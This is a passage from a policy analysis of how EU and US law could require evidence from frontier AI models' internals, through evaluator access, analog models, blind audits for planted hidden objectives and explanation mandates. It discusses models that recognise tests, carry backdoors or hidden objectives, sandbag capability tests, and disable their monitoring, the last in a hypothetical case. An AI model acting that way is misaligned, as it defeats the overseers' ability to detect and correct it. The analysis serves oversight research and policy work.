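Apollo Research therefore asks for raw chains of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has built a tool that suppresses the model's recognition of tests, outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent. Apollo has an interest in wider access because it evaluates models for their developers, but the o3 result still shows what black-box testers miss.

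The EU's Code already entitles evaluators to activations and gradients where the assessment needs them. The sample clause adds a minimum level of access even if the evaluator has no method ready, a minimum length of time, and some independence from the developer in how the evaluator is chosen. The time requirement matters because evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also found that evaluators often cannot verify what companies tell them about a model.

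Developers could comply now, since their staff already have this access. Anthropic has voluntarily given some of it to METR, an outside evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

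A company can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

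Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give that last account in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they also tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. In one, they trained probes to detect lies that four open models had been instructed to tell. Without any activations, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. With activations from the layer nearest the output, probes reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

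Access to one layer, which a lawmaker worried about trade secrets might settle for, may be enough to detect familiar kinds of lies. But the same probes, with full access and the most data, averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds, and extra access made them worse on one new kind. The probes had apparently overfitted to the training examples. Goyal and colleagues note that these scores are only a lower bound on what the same access would allow, because a better method could get more out of it. Circuit tracing, for example, needs access to far more than one layer.

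Access to a model's internals also makes an evaluator harder to fool. In another of the simulations, a dishonest developer answered a query by returning the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, and auditors did better the more of the model's internals they saw. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the sizes of the gains mean little for frontier models. But any evaluator who sees only answers has to trust that they come from the model the company will release.

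Companies' main objection is that access exposes their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that evaluators would take information to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Protecting secrets can conflict with evaluating a model's risk, because the facts a company most wants to protect can be the ones that bear on that risk.

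An evaluator doesn't need to hold the weights. She can send queries to the developer's servers, which return the activations or run the model with a chosen pattern suppressed. But some of the work depends on knowing the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't disclose even to METR. An evaluator could train a probe without that knowledge but could hardly trace a circuit, so an equal-access clause would have to say whether it covers architecture.

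Outside testing can create security risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that four Claude models reached the open internet during evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now makes partners meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Running a model with tools in a poorly sealed environment differs from reading its activations on the developer's premises, but an access rule would probably cover both, so it would also have to put security duties on evaluators.

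A developer could still satisfy an access rule without making anything safer. It could provide the required 20 days through a slow interface, to an evaluator with two staff, and go ahead with its release plans whatever the evaluator said. The rule doesn't require anyone to find anything. It would be more useful if the evaluator had to tell the regulator what it had tried and failed to check.

### A small model that anyone can inspect

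To avoid the dispute over weights, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* that each developer of a frontier model also publish a smaller one, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months of the large model's release. The developer would train the small model on the same data and then distil it from the large one. Anyone could download the weights and study them. Regulators could fine developers that did not comply or suspend their later releases.

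The proposal depends on findings from a small model also holding for a large one, and there is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and found a direction in the activations of a model with 0.5 billion parameters that switched it off. When they translated the direction for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate in those models fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Other researchers transferred similar directions from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

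Those experiments transferred findings between models that differed in size by at most about eight times, while the mandate would require transfer across a difference of 20 to 200 times. Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale. Loss of control is a likely example, since a small model may lack the skill to evade human control. A developer could also distil the small model from carefully chosen outputs, and outsiders would then inspect a model that behaves better than the product.

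The estimated cost is $92,759 for a model of 8 billion parameters, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. That looks too low if the developer uses the same data as for the large model. Training on the 16 trillion tokens that Llama-3-405B's compute implies would take 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10¹² ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ operations. At the effective chip speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 530,000 chip-hours, compared with 5,700 in the proposal's budget. At the proposal's price of $12.29 an hour, the training would cost about $6.6 million. It would still use only 2% of the large model's compute, so the proposal remains workable, but a company near the EU threshold would notice the expense.

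Under the size rule, a company that published an analog with 8 billion parameters would also reveal that its large model has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. Few rivals would learn much from such a wide range.

Analog models would help researchers build better tools and let far more people take part in the research. But they are poor evidence about a particular frontier model, and because they come out after it, they could not affect the decision to release it.

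### An audit with a measured miss rate

A clean report from an evaluator means little to a regulator who doesn't know the miss rate of the methods behind it, and a law could require someone to measure that rate:

> The developer shall have an independent team audit the model with methods that, in blind trials on comparable models, found at least 75% of planted hidden objectives and wrongly flagged at most 5% of models that had none.

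The regulator or a standards body would prepare the trial. It would take a model similar to the one awaiting release, train some copies to have a hidden objective, give others harmless extra training, and keep a private record of which were which. The audit team would examine the copies and then use the same methods on the real model. The regulator would receive the team's findings, along with how often the team detected a hidden objective and how often it wrongly flagged a harmless copy. It could check both rates itself against the record.

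The trial needs at least 71 copies, 11 doctored and about 60 sound. A method that catches 75% of objectives would find all of them in 11 doctored copies only about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04), so a team that finds 11 out of 11 has shown, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is higher than 75%. A team that misses one needs to find 17 out of 18. To show that it flags no more than 5% of sound models, the team has to clear about 60 sound copies without a mistake, by the rule of three. AuditBench, the collection of test models described earlier, has 56, all with a hidden behaviour.

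Judging by the results of the auditing games, current methods would fail. A regulator who imposed the clause today would have to block every release or accept trials so easy that passing them meant nothing. A more sensible first step would be to require developers to measure and report both rates, without setting a minimum. The AI Office would then know that a clean result came from a method that finds, say, four objectives in ten.

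Much would depend on how "comparable" is defined. A team that knows what kind of objective to expect can tune its tools to that kind, and the tools may then do badly on others, as the lie-detecting probes did. The trial should therefore include kinds of objective that the team has not seen, and someone other than the developer should choose them.

Another objection is that developers would train their models to look good to the tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which people optimise for a measure once it becomes a compliance target and neglect what it stood for. Choosing among versions by audit result can have the same effect, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company trains five candidate versions, each with a hidden objective, audits them all and releases one that passes. If the audit detects 75% of hidden objectives and its misses are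 independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

The law could require developers to report every audit of every candidate, which would reveal this kind of selection. It could also bar developers from using the audit's tools in training and let auditors keep some methods secret. These measures would help less over time, because the developer's researchers read the same papers as the auditors.

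The requirement would also cost smaller companies proportionally more. If a trial and audit cost $5 million, that would be about 0.8% of annual revenue for a company taking in $600 million and 0.025% for one taking in $20 billion. Large companies also employ most of the people who could do the work. A regulator could narrow the difference by paying for the test models and letting several developers rely on one trial if their models are similar enough. It could also limit the rule to models whose abilities justify it.

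### Explaining a dangerous behaviour before release

The strictest rule is the only one that would demand understanding in the ordinary sense of the word:

> The developer shall not release the model before identifying the internal steps that lead the model to attempt or refuse each listed dangerous behaviour, and showing that altering those steps changes the behaviour as predicted.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes closest to a draft standard for such evidence. It overstates what current law requires, since neither the Code nor SB 53 makes a developer prove that its model has no hidden objective, but its protocol is specific enough to judge.

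A developer would start with a testable claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a bioweapon. Along with refusal rates, the developer would supply a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for such help. The developer would also identify components of the network whose removal makes the model largely stop refusing, and show that this mechanism emerged during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all this inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights hidden, with computing time fixed at about one day on one H100 chip. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

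The developer could not negotiate lower minimum standards. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples it was not trained on, and removing the components would have to lower refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

Both minimums are less demanding than they sound. If the probe's scores for harmless and dangerous prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a probe set to flag 1% of harmless prompts catches only half of the dangerous ones. At an AUROC of 0.67, the average on unfamiliar lies in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, it would catch about 4%. For the removal test, suppose that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between test sets. Read literally, the rule would accept a mechanism whose removal lowers refusals to 96.5%, although that mechanism would explain almost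 none of the refusals.

Seth and Sankarapu do not want a mandate. They think enclaves can now handle probes, and removal experiments on a smaller scale, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of tests for models above about 405 billion. The full tests are therefore not yet possible on the models that worry legislators. They argue that developers who train a model to pass would find it harder to fake three kinds of evidence than one. That is true, but agreement between the three would still not show that the mechanism plays the same role outside the test.

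A rule of this kind would also work best where it is least needed, on behaviours that tests can already measure well. Researchers can trace a refusal because they can make the model refuse as often as they like, which also makes refusals easy to test. If a model has never tried to escape control, there is no behaviour to trace. A developer could explain a dozen refusals perfectly without addressing loss of control. It could also define each listed behaviour so narrowly that the explanation covered only the prompts it had studied.

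A mandate could also tie developers to one line of research. If a law written in 2023 had required full reverse-engineering, companies would have had to continue that work even after leading researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, gave it up in 2025. The sample clause requires successful predictions without naming a method, so developers can change tools. Prediction tests can also become outdated, so a law would need regular review. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review of the DeepMind team's new approach, supports measuring tools on practical tasks but raises the question of how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking safety.

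Sengupta and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the pilot protocol, would go further and have developers build models that are designed to be inspected. These models would consist of separable modules, with fewer concepts sharing each unit, and would keep tamper-proof logs of internal states for auditors. Sengupta and colleagues accept that these constraints reduce capability somewhat. Their proposal makes more sense as a research programme than as a legal duty, which would mandate an architecture before anyone knew whether it worked at frontier scale and would favour developers in countries without the duty.

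Some sceptics doubt that the effort is worthwhile. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, that large models are complex systems and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to a few simple mechanisms. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activations. If they are right, a duty to explain how models work inside would take researchers away from better safeguards, such as monitors and permissions that limit the damage a model can do whatever its aims.

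This seems to me the best reason not to adopt the explanation rule now. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls and evidence from internals answer different questions and belong together. They are right in principle, but in practice the same small group of researchers would do both jobs. The argument is much weaker against access, because the broad patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study are in the activations, and it hardly counts against disclosure. Governments can also support the research without delaying any release. The memo recommends public funding, research agreements between agencies and interpretability groups, and a preference for more interpretable systems in federal purchasing, with poor understanding counted against a system.

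### Two models under the same law

How much of this should be required of a developer depends on what its model can do. Suppose a developer called Cedar has trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold and well below California's, and another called Elm has trained one with 1.2 × 10²⁶, which falls under both laws. Both companies place a model in their loss-of-control tier if, when told to try, it can switch off the monitoring in a simulated company network undetected in at least 50 of 100 attempts.

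Cedar's model succeeds 3 times. It might have a hidden objective, but it is not capable enough to do much to pursue it. Cedar would have to disclose any work it had done on the model's internals, or say that it had done none. Requiring more would be a poor use of scarce auditors, because hundreds of models are forecast to pass the threshold within a few years.

Elm's model succeeds 56 times when told to interfere with its monitor, but it never touches the monitor in 500 ordinary jobs without that instruction. Elm therefore knows that the model could disable its monitoring and has seen no sign that it would. Behavioural tests are weakest at ruling out that second possibility if the model can recognise a simulation. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that tests are enough to show that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent. Charnock and colleagues think white-box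 access may suit models whose capabilities have jumped, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

An outside evaluator would therefore get access before release, including to Elm's tool for suppressing the model's recognition of tests. Suppose she repeats the 500 jobs with that recognition pattern suppressed, and the model switches off the monitor in 15 of them. That is 3%, five times the 0.6% bound Elm had planned to report. When she suppresses an unrelated pattern by the same amount, the model switches off the monitor only once. The result doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because suppressing the recognition pattern may have impaired its judgement more generally, but Elm can no longer rely on 500 clean runs to support its case.

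Elm could move the monitor to a machine that the model cannot reach, or limit the jobs the model may do. It could also retrain the model, but it would then have to report the audit of every new candidate. An independent team would look for hidden objectives and report how many planted ones its methods had found in trials, perhaps 9 out of 20. Elm would also investigate the 15 runs, since it now has a behaviour to trace, and report how far it got. The law would not require a complete explanation before release, because nobody can promise one.

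| Rule | Cedar: 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, below the loss-of-control tier | Elm: loss-of-control tier reached |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the work done on internals, or "none" | The same, covering every candidate version |
| Outside access | Only if the regulator asks | Before release, equal to that of Elm's own safety staff |
| Audit with measured rates | Not required | Required; both rates reported, with no minimum at first |
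| Explanation | Not required | Only for dangerous behaviour already observed; reported, but not a condition of release |

The weak point is the test that assigns the tier. If Elm's model deliberately succeeded only 20 times when it could have succeeded 56 times, it would avoid the checks that might reveal the deliberate failure. Elm should therefore train the model further on the task before scoring it, a method that restored underperforming models in the UK institute's experiment. The law could also require outside access at a lower score, such as 20 successes, so that a model would have to hide much more of its ability to avoid inspection.

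## How a requirement could enter the law

Regulators could get some evidence from models' internals without new legislation. EU officials have considerable discretion to fill in the rules for systemic-risk models, while officials in most American states have very little. Regulators would need little legal authority to require companies to disclose their interpretability work, but only a legislature could ban all companies from releasing a model until they can explain its dangerous behaviour.

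### Guidance from the AI Office

The quickest route is for the AI Office to publish guidance on what "state of the art" means in the Code. The European Commission says the office may issue such guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. Signatories have also agreed to read the safety chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", so a company that ignored the guidance could hardly claim to be following the Code.

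The Commission can do this alone, without a vote in the European Parliament. It would probably consult first, as it did on its guidelines about which models the Act covers, which appeared about two months after the consultation closed. Guidance on evaluations could be just as quick, and might include a sentence like this:

> The AI Office considers an evaluation for loss of control state of the art only if the developer has measured how much the result depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

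This does not specify a method, so a company could suppress the relevant pattern in the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or edit the model's written reasoning, as Apollo Research did with o3. Guidance could also establish that outside evaluators need access to a model's activations to test for loss of control. They now have to argue for that access case by case.

But guidance cannot create a duty that the Act and the Code lack. If the Commission fined a company for ignoring the guidance, the company could ask the EU's Court of Justice to rule that the AI Office had gone beyond the text. Guidance could therefore support deeper access for particular evaluations, and perhaps reporting a method's miss rate as part of the Code's accuracy standard. It could not require a general audit or an explanation of the model.

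At meetings of the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office already tells signatories how it interprets their commitments. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the 17 July meeting. One subject was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The other reported subjects were copyright and the study of how people use models after release. CADE's account does not mention how models work inside.

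### The next version of the Code

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It can act sooner if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the rules warrants it. The July 2026 meeting dealt with how to apply the existing text, and CADE reported no plan to revise it.

A review of the Code does not have to change its text. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews with independent experts, less thorough than the original nine-month drafting. They also recommended a way to make emergency updates in very rare cases. If a review began in early 2027 and took six months, a new version could be ready in the second half of that year.

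Signatories would then choose whether to accept it, because the Commission can only invite them to sign an updated Code. They can also leave the Code at any time. A company outside the Code has to show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and access to its models. These burdens give companies a reason to accept a modest addition, but a demanding one could lead some to leave.

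A revised Code could go further than guidance. It could add a line to the Model Report for work on internals, set a minimum period of access for outside evaluators, and have signatories report how often their audit methods miss planted objectives. Signatories already promise not to release a model until they have justified its risks as acceptable. A new version could rule out justifications based only on behavioural evidence for models in the loss-of-control tier, which would come close to making evidence from internals a condition of release. Companies would object that this goes beyond Article 55, and they would have a better case than they had against outside evaluation, because researchers cannot yet say how much evidence from internals would be enough.

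The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, did not make it easier to add such a requirement. It changed the procedure for codes on marking AI-generated content. The Commission now facilitates these codes and writes common rules only if it finds a code inadequate, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The Omnibus left the duties of general-purpose model developers in force, according to a page on an independent website about the Act, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The page lists eleven changes, none of which concerns what developers must find out about a model.

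### Rules for companies that have not signed

A change to Annex XI would bind every developer of a general-purpose model, because the annex's technical file is compulsory for all of them. That includes Meta, which has not signed the Code and so would not be bound by a new version of it. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the annex by delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts itself after consulting experts. Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, but they cannot rewrite the text. The process could take less than a year.

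A disclosure rule would need only one more item in the part of Annex XI on systemic-risk models. Each developer would have to record how it had studied the model's internals, or that it had not. The AI Office could request the file, but the public would not see it. The Commission could not use a delegated act to create a duty to understand models, because the EU treaties allow such acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. It has also been slow to use its delegated powers. For example, it had still not raised the compute threshold in July 2026.

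Harmonised standards are better suited to an audit with measured rates. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. A standard could set how many doctored and undoctored copies of a model a blind trial needs, who prepares them and how the audit team reports its misses. Without such rules, two companies could each report a 75% catch rate from trials of very different difficulty.

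Writing a standard can take years. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards companies needed were still missing as the deadline approached. The Omnibus tells the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay". But in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), that instruction covers only the requirements for high-risk systems and related product laws, not general-purpose models.

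An amendment to the Act could impose any version of the requirement, including a ban on releasing a model before its developer can explain it. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a text. The original Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024, but the Omnibus took just over eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

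That pace is a poor guide to how long a new duty on the largest developers would take. Legislators had to act before 2 August, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied, and most of the law postponed or eased duties. But it also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators can therefore tighten the Act quickly when they agree on the harm. They do not yet agree on the harm from unexplained models, and the Act as adopted in 2024 does not schedule the Commission's first full evaluation until August 2029.

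### State bills and the first audits

California's officials cannot add to the duties in SB 53. The Department of Technology must make recommendations each year, the first by January 2027, but only about the law's definitions. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold on the department's advice, more companies would have to publish a framework, but no company would have to disclose more about its models' internals.

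A new duty therefore needs a new bill. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, so a bill passed in 2027 could apply from January 2028. The easiest version would add an eleventh subject to the framework, such as how the developer uses evidence from a model's internal computation when it assesses catastrophic risk. A company would still have to describe only its "approach", and could say that it does not use such evidence.

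Any stronger requirement would face the opposition that defeated compulsory outside evaluation in 2025. CSIS found that the states' most demanding proposals had failed, while those closest to existing industry practice had become law. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside evaluation but is not close to passing, and Massachusetts' S. 2630 would let companies choose whether to have one, provided they disclose their choice. All nine sets of rules that CSIS compared include duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks, but interpretability is not among the duties they share.

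Some companies now do interpretability work, which may make a disclosure bill easier to pass. The companies with reason to object would be those that do little of it, and they would have to argue publicly against disclosing how little they do.

Annual audits in Illinois begin in January 2028, and what auditors check can still be influenced. Rules or professional standards could specify how to verify a promise like Alder's. They might require the auditor to confirm that the company tested the version it released, see the raw results and record how accurate the probe was. Only the legislature could expand a compliance audit into a study of the model, and it could still do so in 2027, before the first audits.

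New York could act sooner on disclosure, because its new office can write reporting rules without a bill.

### Proposals in Washington

Federal law does not yet require frontier developers to test their models, but the main companies have proposed that it should. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked only for disclosure, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he called for binding regulation. He explains that Anthropic earlier supported transparency laws because detailed rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough, and cites Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws.

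OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days before. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan explains that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and add an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out six conditions that any federal law should meet.

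The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June set up a framework for companies to give the government early access to models. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord in which the companies agreed to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

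| Proposal or arrangement | Who examines the model | Power over release | Models' internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | A government agency or private testers it authorises; compulsory above a compute threshold | The government could block or reverse a release | Not among the elements he lists |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, before every release; a private auditor checks compliance each year | None; a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline | Not in the clauses on evaluation and transparency |
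| ARI's conditions | The government first, approved private assessors later | A defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment | Not among the six conditions |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The federal government, if the company agrees | None in the order | CSIS mentions access to models, without specifying how deep |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor for each company | None; the accord is not enforceable in law | Not among the reported terms: internal controls, an auditor and a board committee |

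Amodei's plan would be the easiest to extend to models' internal workings, because it combines compulsory outside testing with a power to stop a release. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, the automation of AI research and loss of control. If Congress left the methods to the testing body, a standard for testing loss of control could require evidence from a model's activations without a change to the statute.

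He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and the comparison supports both sides of the argument over whether to require developers to understand their models. An aircraft manufacturer seeking US approval for a new type must submit its engineering calculations along with its test reports, so regulators see why a wing should hold as well as evidence that it did. But drug regulators can approve a medicine based on clinical trials even if nobody knows how it works. AI developers are closer to the drug company's position, except that an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a drug cannot do.

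OpenAI's blueprint would require a company to evaluate its models for risks including loss of control and misalignment, and to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". As with the EU's Model Report, the company would have to explain the risks, not how the model works inside, and its evidence could be entirely behavioural.

Khan mainly criticizes the blueprint for relying on methods nobody has. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, and CAISI would develop one together with the companies whose models it tests. Khan also points out that a company could release its model once the deadline passed, so CAISI's evaluation would matter only to the extent that its staff could keep up. In the imaginary case of Elm, an evaluator who needed a month to repeat 500 jobs while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested might reach the deadline just as the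 results became worrying.

ARI objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This fits the state laws but seems too strong for Europe, where signatories to the Code must judge the risks acceptable before release. ARI also gives examples of the government restraining releases without settled rules. In June, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Neither step required evidence from the models' internals, and ARI wants a defined procedure to replace such decisions.

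The September accord creates no duty that a court could enforce. A company could make its promises enforceable in California by copying them into its SB 53 framework, but that would still not require anyone to look inside a model.

### Preemption

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override existing and future state AI laws. An executive order usually cannot override state laws by itself, so the threat to state AI laws depends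 mainly on Congress.

Suppose that in 2027 Congress copies the common parts of the state laws and bars states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks", the phrase in OpenAI's blueprint. In 2028 researchers publish a reliable way to find hidden objectives, and California passes a bill requiring developers to report whether they use it. A company sues, arguing that the bill concerns loss of control, which the federal law already covers. The company would probably win. If it did, California could not act on the new research, New York's office could not write its reporting rule, and a federal law that doesn't mention models' internals would apply to the whole country until Congress changed it.

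Khan describes an earlier danger, a period when neither system would work, because Congress could override the state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop its methods. SB 53's definitions and penalties are already in force. Khan also expects years of litigation over what counts as the same risk.

The companies' argument for a single national rule has some merit, particularly for interpretability. If three states each required a different test of a model's activations, developers would spend researchers' limited time satisfying all three. But Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, or by overriding states only on subjects that a working federal rule covers. ARI proposes something close to the second option. It would allow preemption only for specific functions that Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and only if the federal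 law met ARI's six conditions. Even under this proposal, a state rule on activations might fall within the federal testing function, so the federal law would have to state whether its tests cover activations.

### Who would do the work

All these routes depend on people and facilities that are in short supply. The EU's guidance route, for example, requires someone at the AI Office to notice when a new method for detecting deception qualifies as the state of the art. In 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs warned that nobody had this job because the office's staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines. They recommended a separate unit to follow frontier research, and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also suggested recruiting as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by paying technical staff well above normal government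 rates and sending recruiters to California.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. ARI argues that no independent private market for checking frontier models exists yet, and that the government should do the checking until one develops. Khan adds that there are only about five frontier companies in the United States, so a single public body might be quicker and more independent than a new industry. Illinois has chosen private auditors. Its first audits will begin a year before California's register of AI auditors has to open, so the earliest auditors will work without that check on their qualifications.

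Auditors also need a secure place to work. The US government has secure computing facilities and classified knowledge of weapons, but Khan notes that it lacks usable arrangements for clearances and for sharing data between agencies. CSIS reports that CAISI has testing agreements that let it examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements could give government researchers experience with models' internals if the companies let them study activations.

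Agreeing on measurements may take the longest. Khan compares the task with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Defining a successful explanation of a model's behaviour is harder. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports a suggestion from researchers that NIST set up a working group on standards for interpretability and control.

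The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for investment in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs", although CSIS found few details of how the administration would carry this out. The federation's memo proposes that the White House make interpretability a priority in the national strategy for AI research, that budget officials tell agencies to follow it, and that Congress fund grants, prizes and tax credits. It also proposes that agencies such as DARPA, the defence research agency, sign agreements with companies and interpretability groups, first to find security weaknesses in models and then to use interpretability tools to fix them.

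California's SB 53 provides for a smaller scheme, a public computing cluster called CalCompute that could let university researchers study large open models, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The federation's plan also depends on funding, in its case from Congress, and the research strategy it would use has a horizon of three to five years. Tools that Congress paid for in 2027 might not be ready until 2030 or later, at least two years after the first audits in Illinois.
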